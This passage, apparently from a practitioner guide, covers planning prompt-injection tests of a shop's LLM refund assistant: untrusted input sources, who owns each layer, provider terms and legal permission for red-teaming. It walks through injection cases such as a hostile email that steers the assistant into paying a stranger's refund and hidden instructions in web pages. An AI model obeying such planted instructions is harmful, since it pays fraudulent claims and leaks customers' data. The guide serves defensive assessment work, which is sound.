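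Many threat models, like CaMeL's, also trust the user. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the system prompt and the user's prompt are generally treated as trusted, and tool results as untrusted. Trusting the user makes sense for an assistant that manages its user's own mail, but not for one that pays refunds to its users.

*Trident* treats every data source as untrusted and doesn't allow that to change while the agent runs, so only the user still has to be classified as trusted or untrusted. This is the best default for designing safeguards, but it doesn't help an assessor who has two weeks decide whether to use them to test the mailbox or the help articles.

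A graded scheme is more useful for that. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Guides the Agent?*, start by treating all outside providers of context as untrustworthy, including databases and document stores, but then ask how much authority each one has. Their system looks for the passage that led to a tool call and rejects the call if

$$\Pi(\rho(\hat{\tau})) < R_y$$

Here $\hat{\tau}$ is the passage, $\rho$ identifies its provider, $\Pi$ is the authority the owner's policy gives that provider, and $R_y$ is the minimum authority the action $y$ requires. The shop might let a help article influence the wording of a reply but never be the reason for a refund.

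In tests, the system caught 93.4% of unauthorized calls and wrongly flagged 6.7% of legitimate ones. At that rate, 300 legitimate calls would produce about 20 false alarms. The system also needs the model's internal attention values, which the shop can't access because another company hosts the model. The shop can still write down the comparison for each source and action, but its code can't identify which passage caused a particular call.

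Looking only for sources that might contain commands also misses text that changes an agent's decision without giving any instruction. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) makes this point with the example of an agent that reviews scientific papers. In the shop's case, a help article might wrongly state that customers never need a photo to get a refund for a damaged kettle. An injection filter would let this through as an ordinary sentence about policy, and the assistant would pay more claims. The list should therefore include every source that informs a decision about money or personal data, however unlikely it is to contain commands.

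### Checking that the list is complete

The developers may have left a source off the list for the same reason they left it unprotected, so an assessor shouldn't rely on interviews alone. The refund assistant's own code sends every request to the model, so the shop can save them. The assessor can then take a sample of these requests and match each passage to a row in the table. Any passage that doesn't match points to a missing source.

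Untrusted sources are quicker to list when inputs are labeled by origin. *A2AS* (2025) proposes wrapping each outside input in tags that identify its source, so that engineers can log everything from a given tool or raise an alert when the system prompt changes. Developers can tag only the inputs they know about, so the assessor should examine untagged text most closely.

Saved requests show only what happened during the sample. To find routes that ordinary tickets rarely use, the assessor can put a different harmless string in every place where an outsider can enter text, including file names and subject lines, then search the requests for those strings. Saxton (2026) did something similar in *Hidden prompts in web content*, hiding six instructions in a fake council page about bin collections. Four of them reached the model as ordinary text. The software that extracted the page's text dropped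 the other two, one in an HTML comment and one in an image description.

Bing Chat, by contrast, did receive instructions from HTML comments in the 2023 tests. Whether hidden text gets through depends on the extractor, so a result from one application is weak evidence about another. Meaningless strings are better than instructions for testing a route, because a model may receive an instruction and ignore it, and the assessor would then wrongly conclude that the route was closed.

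Some text appears only when something goes wrong. The assessor should enter an order number that doesn't exist, request a refund above $200 and have the assistant email an invalid address, then look at what comes back. Repeating the search after the test tickets close is also worthwhile, in case their text returns as past tickets.

Listing the sources is harder when another company controls the code that assembles the context. Greshake and colleagues couldn't determine how feasible their attack on code completion was in practice, because the methods for choosing which code to include were proprietary. Ravia's team didn't know exactly how Copilot selected emails. The assessor can ask the supplier. If that doesn't settle it, the assessor should record the source as unknown and assume that anyone can write to it.

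Even a complete list needs a date and someone responsible for updating it. If Cline had made one on 20 December 2025, it would have been incomplete the next day, when the developers added the agent that read issue titles.

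## Who owns the model, application and infrastructure layers (from 2023)

The list of untrusted sources tells an assessor where hostile text can come from. Before choosing what to test, the assessor also needs to know who could fix a weakness, because several companies may run parts of the same assistant. The parts fall into three layers:

- The model layer contains the weights, the safety training that shaped them, and any filters that the model provider runs on inputs and outputs.
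- The application layer contains the system prompt, retrieval, the tools, and the orchestration, which is the code that assembles the context window and runs tool calls.
- The infrastructure layer contains the servers and networks, the accounts and keys that identify each program, and the logs.

The same symptom can come from any of these layers. Suppose a customer of the shop receives a stranger's address. The model may have followed an injected instruction, `lookup_order` may return more data than it should, or someone may have left the logs on a public server.

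Some parts belong to two layers. The service account, for example, is infrastructure, but the application's designer decided which records it could read. In such cases it is best to record the person who can change the setting as the owner.

### The main schemes for dividing responsibility

Amazon Web Services (AWS) introduced a scheme for generative AI in 2023. The current version, the *AI Security Scoping Matrix*, sorts applications into five categories by how much of the model and its data the organisation owns. AWS calls these categories "scopes", but they are unrelated to the scope of a test.

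1. Employees use a public AI service on ordinary consumer terms.
2. The organisation buys business software that includes AI features.
3. The organisation builds its own application on another company's model.
4. The organisation also trains that model further on its own data.
5. The organisation trains a model from scratch.

AWS's example of a Scope 3 application is a customer support chatbot that uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a service for renting models, so the refund assistant is also in Scope 3. According to AWS's *Securing generative AI*, a Scope 3 customer controls the application and its data, while the provider controls the model and its training data.

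AWS's companion scheme for agents, the *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, has four scopes based on how independently the agent acts. The refund assistant is in Scope 3 here as well, because once a ticket starts it, it pays refunds without anyone's approval. If employees approved every refund, it would move to Scope 2. Because both matrices have a Scope 3, the label is ambiguous in a plan without the matrix's name.

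Microsoft also uses three layers but divides the system differently. Its platform layer combines the model with the infrastructure that runs it, its application layer is much like the one above, and its usage layer covers users' accounts, training and policies. Responsibility generally belongs to whoever performs the task, so it depends on what the customer buys. For a finished product such as Copilot, Microsoft runs the platform and application layers. For a hosted model on Azure, it shares responsibility with the customer for the model's design, tuning and integration. Customers who run their own model on rented machines secure the model themselves.

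Microsoft, which sells finished products, recommends starting with them because they require the least expertise from the customer. But companies that used Copilot in early 2025 could not fix the EchoLeak flaw themselves and had to wait for Microsoft.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, divides responsibility control by control. Its *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) began with 243 controls, and *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) gives 247 for the current version. The matrix has five roles: model provider, orchestrated service provider (which supplies the platform that connects models to other software), application provider, cloud service provider and AI customer. The shop is both an application provider and, for the model, an AI customer.

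The most recent of these schemes is the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group. It has five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. CoSAI wants exactly one accountable party for each component, so that companies don't blame each other during an incident. It also notes that AWS has published no shared responsibility model for AI, although AWS's guidance on Scope 3 serves many of the same purposes.

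### Where the schemes disagree

The schemes assign filtering to different parties. In a table of components, CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for content filtering and moderation, with the application developer in a supporting role. The Cloud Security Alliance asks every provider to validate inputs, including the company that builds the application. If a hostile email got through, the shop could use CoSAI's table to blame the model provider, but under the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix it would also have to explain why it had no filter of its own. CoSAI's list of developers' duties also includes input validation, so its document assigns filtering differently in different places.

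The disagreement over who secures tool calls matters more. CoSAI gives the supplier of the agent platform or framework "primary responsibility" for safety controls around tool execution, and gives the application developer a supporting role. AWS and Microsoft both treat these controls as part of the customer's application. Microsoft says that organisations decide at the application layer what an agent may do and how to enforce its permissions. Mellafe Zuvic's audit suggests that AWS and Microsoft are closer to current practice. None of the three toolkits he examined checked the arguments of a tool call by default, so a team that relied on CoSAI's assignment would leave those arguments unchecked.

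CoSAI's answer also depends on the agent's autonomy, rated from 0 to 5. At levels 2 and 3, where people approve the agent's plans or actively monitor it, the application developer is accountable for its behaviour. At levels 4 and 5, the platform's supplier shares that accountability, which is hard to reconcile with the rule of one accountable party. The refund assistant is probably at level 4, since nobody is likely to monitor 300 tickets a day as it handles them. But a company that gives away a toolkit has probably not agreed to share accountability for the shop's refunds.

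The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) include "prompt differentiation", a control for enabling the model to distinguish instructions from data, which current models cannot yet fully do. Providers are supposed to build this with techniques such as marker strings and standard templates, and customers are supposed to check it through audits or documents. The shop would have to do both. An assessor can confirm that the application marks its data, but not that the model will treat the marked text as data. Ye and colleagues found cases in which the writing style of a passage mattered far more than its tags.

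### The refund assistant under three hosting arrangements

Whoever is accountable on paper, only some of the parties can make a given repair. This depends on where the model runs, and there are three common arrangements:

- The shop calls the model through the model provider's own service.
- The shop rents the same model through a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock.
- The shop downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, and runs it on machines it controls.

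The refund assistant uses a model that another company hosts, so one of the first two applies. The third shows what would change if the shop hosted a model itself.

| Weakness | Who can fix it: provider's service | Who can fix it: cloud platform | Who can fix it: shop's own machines | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model obeys a hostile email | Model provider | Model provider | The shop, by retraining or replacing the model | Test to compare models and estimate risk |
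| A built-in filter misses the email | Model provider | Model provider or cloud platform | The shop, which has to supply the filter | Test the filters the shop can configure |
| `issue_refund` accepts any order | The shop | The shop | The shop | Test first |
| The service account can read every record | The shop | The shop | The shop | Examine the permissions first |
| The software that serves the model is out of date | Model provider | Cloud platform | The shop | Test if the shop runs it, otherwise ask for evidence |
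| Someone has altered the model's files | Model provider | Model provider or cloud platform | The shop | Verify the files if the shop holds them, otherwise ask for evidence |

The refund check and the service account come first because the shop can fix them under every arrangement. Testing the model is still worthwhile, but the shop will usually respond to a bad result by choosing another model or tightening its own code.

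A cloud platform adds a third company. AWS advises customers to check the terms of both the cloud service and the model. Those terms also affect who must permit a test. The platform may offer extra controls. According to AWS, a customer usually can't adjust a model provider's own filters but can add a configurable set called Guardrails. Those settings are worth testing because the shop is responsible for mistakes in them. *Configuration and vulnerability analysis in Amazon Bedrock* describes configuration as a responsibility that AWS and the customer share.

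If the shop hosted the model itself, it would have more to protect and would need to verify that the model's files came from a trusted source, hadn't been modified and contained no known vulnerabilities. AWS expects the provider to do this when the customer uses a hosted model. Hosting the model would let the shop use defences that need access to the model's internals, such as Gao and colleagues' method for finding the passage behind a tool call, but the shop would lose any repairs a hosting company would make. CoSAI holds the model provider accountable for built-in safety guardrails even when the customer hosts the model, but a developer can't patch copies that others have already downloaded.

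For layers the shop doesn't control, an assessor can often examine evidence from the supplier instead of running tests. CoSAI suggests that a model provider supply at least a model card (a document on the model's capabilities and limits), an account of its training data, results of bias and attack tests, and a list of software components. It suggests that a cloud platform supply at least an independent audit of its security controls, a summary of penetration tests, and its commitments on incident response. The Cloud Security Alliance has a questionnaire for the same purpose, with 320 questions in the version Bregkou describes.

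These documents are useful for choosing suppliers, but they can't show whether the shop connected the parts safely, because the suppliers have never seen the refund assistant.

### When the model obeys and the application pays

The toaster buyer's email is a difficult case because two layers fail together. The model follows the email's instructions while working on the kettle customer's ticket, and the application code pays the refund because it is within the code's amount and hourly limits.

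None of the schemes covers this exact case, but each gives a fairly clear idea of how its publisher would divide the blame.

| Scheme | The model obeyed the email | The application ran the call |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | The shop should have assumed that this could happen | The shop failed to authorize the action |
| Microsoft | Whoever runs the AI platform failed to filter the input | The shop failed to inspect what passed between the model and its tools |
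| Cloud Security Alliance | Every provider, including the shop, had a duty to validate input and mark data | The shop failed to set a security boundary for its agent |
| CoSAI | The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility | The toolkit's supplier has primary responsibility in one passage, and the shop is accountable in another |

CoSAI works through a similar attack, in which prompt injection makes a customer service chatbot expose personal data. It holds the model provider accountable for the base model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses. The application developer is accountable for the guardrails and access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data, and the deploying organisation for deciding which data the chatbot could reach. The shop is both developer and deployer, so it would be accountable for most of the failure.

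The shop has something to fix under all four schemes. AWS gives the most practical remedy, using the example of a chatbot that looks up order histories. The application sends the logged-in customer's identity with every request, and the order system returns only that customer's orders. A customer can tell the model to pretend she is someone else, but the order system still uses her real identity. If `issue_refund` worked this way, the kettle customer's identity would be sent with the call, and the payment system would reject the toaster refund.

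Matching identities wouldn't catch a customer who lies about damage to his own order. A hostile email could also misuse the kettle customer's rights while her ticket was open, for example by having the assistant look up her address and email it to a stranger. The shop would need a separate rule for where `send_email` may send her details.

An assessor can separate the two flaws by first testing the application code without the model. In a test copy of the system, the assessor writes the `issue_refund` call by hand, with the toaster's order number and the kettle customer's ticket, and gives it to the code. If the code issues the refund, the application has a flaw no matter which model the shop uses. The assessor can then send the email through the complete assistant to measure how often the model produces that call. The report should list these as separate findings because the shop can fix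 the first itself but can only report the second to the model provider.

A scheme that assigns accountability doesn't determine who bears the loss. CoSAI leaves consequences to law and contracts, and advises companies to settle them with their suppliers. It also mentions a Canadian ruling that made an airline pay a customer $812.02 because its chatbot had contradicted its policy on bereavement fares. That case involved a wrong answer rather than an attack, but the shop should also expect its customers to hold it responsible first.

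### When the provider changes the model

A model provider can change how the refund assistant behaves without the shop changing anything. Suppose an assessor sends the toaster email several times in June and the model ignores its instructions every time. In September the provider replaces the model under the same name, and the new version follows them. The shop's code, prompts and permissions have not changed since the June assessment, but the assistant now pays the refund. Newer models usually resist injection better, but OpenAI reported a lower robustness score for GPT-5.5.

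The application had lacked a check all along. In June the shop was relying on the model to make up for that, and could not control how long the model would do so.

The shop can reduce this risk by requesting a fixed version of the model where the provider offers one. Slides from AWS (2024) describe Scope 3 as building on a "versioned" model. However, filters that run beside the model can still change, and the provider will eventually retire the version. CoSAI expects model providers to publish version changes and vulnerabilities, but this helps only if someone at the shop reads the notices.

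The shop can also save the assessor's attacks and run them again on a schedule. It needs quite a lot of them. If an update raised the true success rate from zero to 2%, a set of 20 independent attacks would have a 33% chance of revealing it:

$$1-(1-0.02)^{20}\approx 0.33$$

With 100 attacks the chance would be 87%. Real attacks tend to resemble one another, so the actual chance would probably be lower. A test of the refund check doesn't need this repetition, because ordinary code gives the same answer until someone changes it. The shop should run that test whenever its own programmers release a new version.

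### What Microsoft's red team learned from 100 products

The best-known evidence for testing whole systems comes from Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses. In January 2025 the team published lessons from 80 operations on 100 products since 2021. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* reports that 45% of the products were applications and features, 24% were models, 16% were plugins and 15% were copilots. About three quarters of the products were therefore built around a model.

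One of the flaws had little to do with the model. A video-processing system used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for converting video. An attacker who uploaded a malicious file could have reached internal resources and gained extra privileges. The refund assistant could have a similar flaw if the shop used an old image library to shrink customers' photos before the model received them. A test that consisted only of hostile prompts would miss this flaw because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

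The team also advised testers to begin with what a product does. The same model poses different risks when it summarises medical records than when it helps with creative writing. In the team's experience, real attackers tend to prefer easy methods, such as simple injections, to ones that require many carefully optimised queries. For each operation, the team recorded the type of person it was imitating, the system, the techniques, the weakness that made them work, and the resulting harm. Recording the weakness separately from the harm makes it easier to see which layer needs repair.

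The percentages describe what the team tested, not where it found the flaws, so they can't show that most weaknesses are outside the model. Microsoft also develops models, applications and cloud services, so its red team can report a problem in any of them to a colleague. The shop's assessor can't do that, so it's even more important for them to know who owns each part before the test.

### What the EU AI Act requires of suppliers

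If the shop served customers in the EU, the AI Act would impose some legal duties. The Act uses different terms from the schemes. It calls a company that builds an AI system and puts it into service under its own name a "provider", and one that uses a system in its work a "deployer". The shop would be both, and the company behind the model would be the provider of a "general-purpose AI model".

Article 53 requires these model companies to document their models' capabilities and limitations for businesses that build on them. This duty took effect on 2 August 2025, though companies have until 2 August 2027 for models already on the market. The Act lets the European Commission fine model companies from 2 August 2026. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A shop that downloaded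 an open-weight model might therefore have no legal right to the documents an assessor would want.

Article 25 also requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, and their component suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the suppliers will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. An assessor of a hiring tool should ask for these agreements, because they may settle who has to cooperate with a test. The refund assistant doesn't appear to fit any of the high-risk categories.

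Under the Act, most duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, so the owner of such a system should confirm which date applies.

Neither article determines who must repair the refund assistant after an injection. The Act barely covers many ordinary security measures, and Bregkou counts 85 of the 247 controls in the AI Controls Matrix that have no counterpart in it. Her comparison starts from the matrix, so it doesn't show whether a company that adopted all 247 would comply with the Act.

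## Permission to test an application built on someone else's model (from 2024)

The shop can let an assessor attack the refund assistant, but it can't give permission on behalf of the other companies whose systems the test will use. The assistant sends every hostile email in the test to the model provider's servers as part of a request under the shop's account. If the attack succeeds, the assistant may then contact the payment company or send mail through another firm's server. In 2008, Scarfone and colleagues called for written consent from other companies, but they were thinking of networks, where each address has an owner. With a hosted model, it is less obvious whether a test attacks the provider's system or merely uses it.

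### The safe harbor proposal of March 2024

Researchers who tested models without an invitation met this problem early. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argued that AI companies' terms of service discouraged honest safety research as well as abuse. The terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited common research techniques such as jailbreaking. Researchers who used these techniques risked losing their accounts or being sued.

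Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. In one case they describe, the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, helped show that Midjourney's image generator had a plagiarism problem, and the company repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning. The lost subscriptions soon added up to hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account.

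They kept most of the other cases anonymous, so it is hard to judge how common suspensions were or what triggered them. They also say that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. Their evidence that researchers were avoiding some topics comes from informal discussions with colleagues, which left out anyone who had already given up.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposed that companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue over good-faith research that followed its disclosure rules, and would waive any terms that forbade the research. Under a technical safe harbor, it would try not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would restore any that it had suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would stay within scope, report flaws promptly and stop if they came across other people's data.

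One objection is that attackers would call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that legal protection would depend on a person's conduct, so anyone who broke the rules would lose it. This works less well for decisions about blocking accounts, because a provider may have to decide before it knows what someone is doing. For these cases, Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance, or that companies could offer a proper appeal after blocking someone.

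They also insisted that a company should not be the only judge of good faith. OpenAI widened its safe harbor to include some research on models after reading an early draft. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) still leaves that judgement to Anthropic alone. It also excludes third-party systems and adversarial testing of Anthropic's models, so it wouldn't protect a test of the refund assistant.

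Unlike an uninvited researcher, the shop's assessor has the application owner's permission. But in both cases the provider receives hostile prompts from a customer's account, and here the account belongs to the shop. The shop could lose its refund assistant, just as Southen lost access to an image generator. A three-day suspension would leave the shop's employees with 900 tickets.

According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an entire organisation can lose access after repeated policy violations, so running the test in a separate project may not protect the live assistant. Under the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI must make reasonable efforts to warn a customer before a suspension, but can suspend without notice if necessary. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, lists a newer version dated 1 January 2026. The site's summary of that version still includes policy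 violations among the grounds for suspension.

### The law on authorization

Longpre and colleagues were mainly concerned about two US laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorization or exceed their authorized access. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who bypass technical protections on copyrighted work. Breaking either law can also be a crime. The copyright law's criminal penalties apply particularly to people who act wilfully and for commercial gain, so an assessor who charges a fee has more reason to be careful than an academic.

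The shop's written permission deals with the first law for the shop's own computers. It is harder to say whether a hostile prompt exceeds authorized access to the provider's computers. The shop pays to send text to the model, but the provider's terms may forbid that text. Longpre and colleagues call the legal analysis complicated and don't settle it. They give an example of how a company might argue. When OpenAI tried to get a lawsuit by the New York Times dismissed, it alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

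In 2022 the US Justice Department adopted a policy that "good-faith security research should not be charged". To qualify, a person must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way meant to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to improve security or safety. The refund assistant's test fits this description well. A test for biased or offensive answers fits less well, and Longpre and colleagues had to widen the definition to include such work.

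The policy concerns criminal charges, so a company can still sue an assessor. A company's safe harbor can rule out a lawsuit by that company, but it doesn't prevent prosecution.

Researchers also petitioned for a copyright exemption to investigate bias in generative AI, but US authorities refused it in 2024. The refusal probably matters little to the shop, because its assessor is testing who can trigger a refund, which doesn't require unlocking copyrighted work.

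These are all US rules, and the sample promises drafted by Longpre and colleagues refer to US statutes. A shop with servers, customers or an assessor in the UK or the EU therefore also needs local legal advice.

### What the providers' current terms say

The terms have changed several times since 2024. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* contain the current rules for their models. ConductAtlas dates the latest version of Anthropic's policy to November 2026. Microsoft publishes rules of engagement for security tests of its online services, including AI.

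| Company | Date | What the rules allow | What the rules forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Effective 20 November 2026 | Model evaluation and benchmarking, within limits on training other models | "Unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" |
| Anthropic | Effective 12 November 2026 | Security tests that the system's owner has authorized | Bypassing guardrails in Anthropic's products without its prior authorization |
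| Microsoft | Undated | Attempts to break out of AI system boundaries, within the customer's own tenant | Exploiting a flaw beyond an initial proof of concept |

Suppose the assessor sends the toaster buyer's email, with its hidden demand for a refund, to the shop's own assistant. Whether this breaks OpenAI's terms depends on the meaning of "unsolicited", which the policy doesn't define. The test is forbidden if OpenAI itself must have asked for it, but allowed if a request from the shop, as the application's owner, is enough. The word "safety" is also ambiguous, because many people would call this a security test.

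OpenAI doesn't seem to object to application owners testing their applications. Its developer guide *Red teaming* offers enterprise customers a managed service for attacking their AI applications and agents. The guide also recommends Promptfoo, an open-source tool that generates hostile test cases, and OpenAI has announced that it will acquire the company behind it. OpenAI would be unlikely to recommend a tool whose normal use broke its terms. Still, the recommendation isn't a waiver, and the shop shouldn't have to rely on it in a dispute over its account.

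Customers of the managed service may submit only code and other assets that they own or are expressly authorized to test, and they need OpenAI's written permission to analyse open-source or other third-party code. If the shop built its assistant with LangChain, it would have to leave out LangChain's code or get OpenAI's permission first.

The ban on circumventing safeguards may also cover the toaster email. The email tries to get around the shop's refund rules, which are not OpenAI's safeguards. But the model may resist the email because OpenAI trained it to resist injection, so a successful attack arguably defeats something OpenAI built. The 2025 services agreement similarly bans bypassing "protective measures or safety mitigations".

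Separating tests by their goal would therefore help. Trying to make the assistant refund a test order targets the shop's own systems, while trying to make it explain how to build a weapon targets the provider's safeguards, and the shop would learn little about its refunds from it. The assessor can leave out the second kind of test or ask the provider for explicit permission to run it.

OpenAI grants exceptions case by case, and they apply only to the approved partner, use and conditions. An exception granted to the shop might therefore not cover the assessor's firm. OpenAI has also run a public bounty program for safety and abuse problems since March (OpenAI, 2026). The program is for reports about OpenAI's own products, so the shop can't treat it as permission to test the refund assistant.

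Anthropic's policy is clearer about the owner's consent, but that consent may not be enough. The policy permits authorized security tests only as an exception to its section on breaking into computers. Another section, on abuse of Anthropic's platform, forbids bypassing its guardrails by instructing the model to produce harmful outputs, and gives prompt injection as an example. The shop's signature satisfies the first section but not the second, which requires authorization from Anthropic. A fraudulent refund may not be a "harmful output" in the intended sense, but it would be safer for the shop to ask Anthropic.

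The policy applies to anyone who submits input, including people who use a product built on Claude, so an assessor who types only into the shop's chat window is bound by it. Anthropic says that a blocked request doesn't by itself mean that someone has violated the policy, so a few refusals during a test needn't cause alarm.

Microsoft gives the most direct permission. It encourages testers to try to bypass restrictions in a system prompt, provided that they work in their own tenant (a customer's separate area of Microsoft's cloud) or have explicit authorization. Its rules cover both the owner of a resource and any consultants the owner hires. If the shop used a model hosted by Microsoft, it could cite these rules when planning the toaster test, but the terms under which it bought the service would still apply.

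Testers must, however, stop after an initial proof of concept and must not look through internal files, copy secrets or move on to other systems. An assessor who got the assistant to return one invented customer's record would have shown that the attack worked, and could use the permission list to count the other exposed records. Microsoft also forbids using its services for phishing, so if its servers carried the shop's mail, the assessor couldn't have the hijacked assistant send deceptive messages to real people.

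### Testing through a cloud platform

A cloud company's permission to test may cover the shop's servers but not the model. AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* lets customers test their own AWS infrastructure without prior approval for listed services. An older answer on AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer forum, quotes guidance that forbids testing AWS services themselves. The assessor could therefore attack the shop's code on a rented server but not the systems that run Amazon Bedrock, and should check whether Bedrock is on the current list.

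According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, automated checks on Bedrock may look for breaches of the model provider's terms as well as AWS's own. If a company sends hostile prompts to Claude through Bedrock, permission from AWS would therefore not settle whether Anthropic allows the test.

Google can also be the model provider, the cloud platform or both. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues listed it among the companies whose terms prohibited jailbreaks, though it was one of only two that gave users any explanation of how they enforced their policies. A company that builds on Gemini should not assume that Google's rules are as permissive as Microsoft's. It should read the current terms for the specific service it uses and ask Google about anything unclear.

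For any of these companies, the request should identify the account, the dates, the people involved and the kinds of attack, with an example such as the toaster email. A request that only mentions "AI red teaming" might get a vague answer. The shop should also save a dated copy of the current terms, since OpenAI changed its terms on 20 November and a test running across that date would have fallen under two versions.

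If the provider is slow to reply, the assessor can start with work that doesn't need the hosted model, such as testing the application code with handwritten tool calls or connecting the application to an open-weight model on the shop's own machines. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers favoured Meta's Llama models partly because they could test them locally without risking an account. These tests can reveal a missing check in the refund code, but they can't show how often the hosted model would follow instructions in a hostile email. Open-weight models also have licences, which the shop should read.

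### Programs for assessors who use AI themselves

The assessor may also want a model's help finding flaws or writing attacks. Providers' safeguards often block such requests, so Anthropic and OpenAI both give verified security professionals access to models that refuse less often. These programs do not give permission to attack the provider's model.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), updated on 6 October, has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming reported flaws. Red Team Access covers authorized penetration testing. Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids. Only organisations can apply for the upper two tiers, so a freelance assessor can't get Red Team Access.

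The shop can't apply on the assessor's behalf either, because Anthropic wants an outside testing firm to submit its own application. Approval covers only the firm's own systems unless it gets a further approval for client work. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team Access in two weeks and on client work in about one more week, but says high demand is causing delays. A firm with neither approval should therefore allow at least three weeks. Anthropic also retains data from enrolled accounts by default, so it is a good idea to keep real customer records out of the assessor's prompts.

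Anthropic's usage policy still applies in full, so a firm with Red Team Access may use Claude to look for flaws in the shop's code but needs Anthropic's authorization to bypass Claude's own guardrails.

OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for more advanced assessments. OpenAI states that approval doesn't authorize activity on systems the user neither owns nor has permission to test. It also forbids using Daybreak for customer-facing traffic. Turning on Daybreak for the refund assistant would also make the test results misleading, because the model would refuse less often than the one customers use.

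### HackerOne's safe harbor and the companies it can bind

HackerOne, which runs programs for companies that invite outsiders to report security flaws, offers the closest thing to a standard version of the 2024 proposal. HackerOne (2026) introduced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action, exempt researchers from some restrictive terms, and support them if someone else makes a claim over authorized research.

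The safe harbor covers behaviour that an ordinary security program might leave out, such as unintended outputs and ways around a model's safety rules. As Longpre and colleagues wanted, the company can't decide alone that a researcher acted in bad faith. It also can't withdraw the protection retroactively.

The promise binds only the company that makes it, and only for AI systems that the company owns or controls. If the shop adopted it, the shop couldn't sue a researcher who followed the rules, but the model provider could still close an account and the payment company could still complain about fraudulent requests. The shop could speak up for the researcher in such a dispute but couldn't end it. HackerOne adds that adopting the safe harbor doesn't change which systems a program covers, so a mailbox that was out of scope would stay out of scope.

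Companies have to opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbor, whereas its older one for ordinary software is on by default in new programs. An AI product's presence on HackerOne therefore doesn't show that the AI safe harbor protects researchers who test it. For example, HackerOne names Anthropic as a customer, but that doesn't mean Anthropic has adopted the AI safe harbor.

A hired assessor needs the safe harbor less than an uninvited researcher does, because a contract can include the same promises and list the exact systems. The safe harbor would be more useful if the shop later invited the public to look for flaws.

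### When the agent under test reaches someone else's system

An assessor testing an ordinary website chooses each request. When the target is an agent, the assessor writes text and the model generates requests in response, so the shop's signed permission may cover every email the assessor writes but not what the assistant does after reading one.

Suppose the assessor's email tells the assistant to send an order's details to a test address. The model might instead send them to a real person whose address is in the context window. Or it might make a series of refund calls that the payment company treats as fraud. An agent with a web browser could do worse, by trying a password or submitting a form on a site whose owner doesn't know about the test. Even if the assessor intended none of this, the other company would have received a request it never authorized.

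The providers leave this risk with their customers. Anthropic's usage policy holds users responsible for what their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. It also forbids looking for flaws in a system without the owner's authorization, so the shop could break Anthropic's terms through something Claude did. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for supervising OpenAI's own agentic features and for what those features do. For an application that a customer builds, like the refund assistant, the 2025 services agreement makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account.

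An instruction in the system prompt to leave real systems alone is poor protection, because the test is an attempt to make the model disregard its instructions. Ordinary software has to enforce the isolation:

1. The assessor tests a copy of the application that holds only invented customers and orders.
2. The copy uses separate credentials that don't work on the live systems.
3. Mock versions of the payment and mail tools record each call and return a realistic answer, without contacting anyone.
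4. A firewall blocks every outgoing connection except the one to the model provider.
5. The shop turns off any tools that run on the provider's servers.

The last step is necessary because the shop's firewall can't block those tools. A hijacked model could still put private text into a web search or fetch a page from a stranger's site.

Greshake and colleagues and Mellafe Zuvic both used mock tools in this way. Isolation should also help an assessor meet the Justice Department's definition of good faith, which requires care to avoid harm. An assessor who gave a hijacked agent live credentials and an open internet connection would find it harder to claim such care.

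Isolation makes the test less realistic. A mock payment system follows only the rules its programmer wrote, so it might approve a refund to a different card that the real company would reject, making the attack look more profitable than it is. That is a smaller problem than sending fraudulent requests to a company that hasn't agreed to receive them, and the shop can compare the mock with the real system later, with the company's consent.

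### The consents the refund assistant's test needs

For the refund assistant, the assessor should settle these permissions before sending the first hostile email.

| Who has to agree | What the consent covers | What to do without it |
|---|---|---|
| The shop | Attacks on the assistant, its code, the service account and the support mailbox | Don't test |
| The model provider | Injection attempts under a named account, on agreed dates | Write the tool calls by hand, or use an open-weight model |
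| The cloud platform, if there is one | Anything its published testing rules don't already allow | Stay within those rules |
| The payment company | Refund requests that the assessor has provoked | Use a mock payment system |
| The company that hosts the mail | Hostile emails to the support address, and the assistant's replies | Put the emails straight into a copy of the mailbox |
| The provider of the assessor's own AI tools | Security work for a client | Work without those tools |

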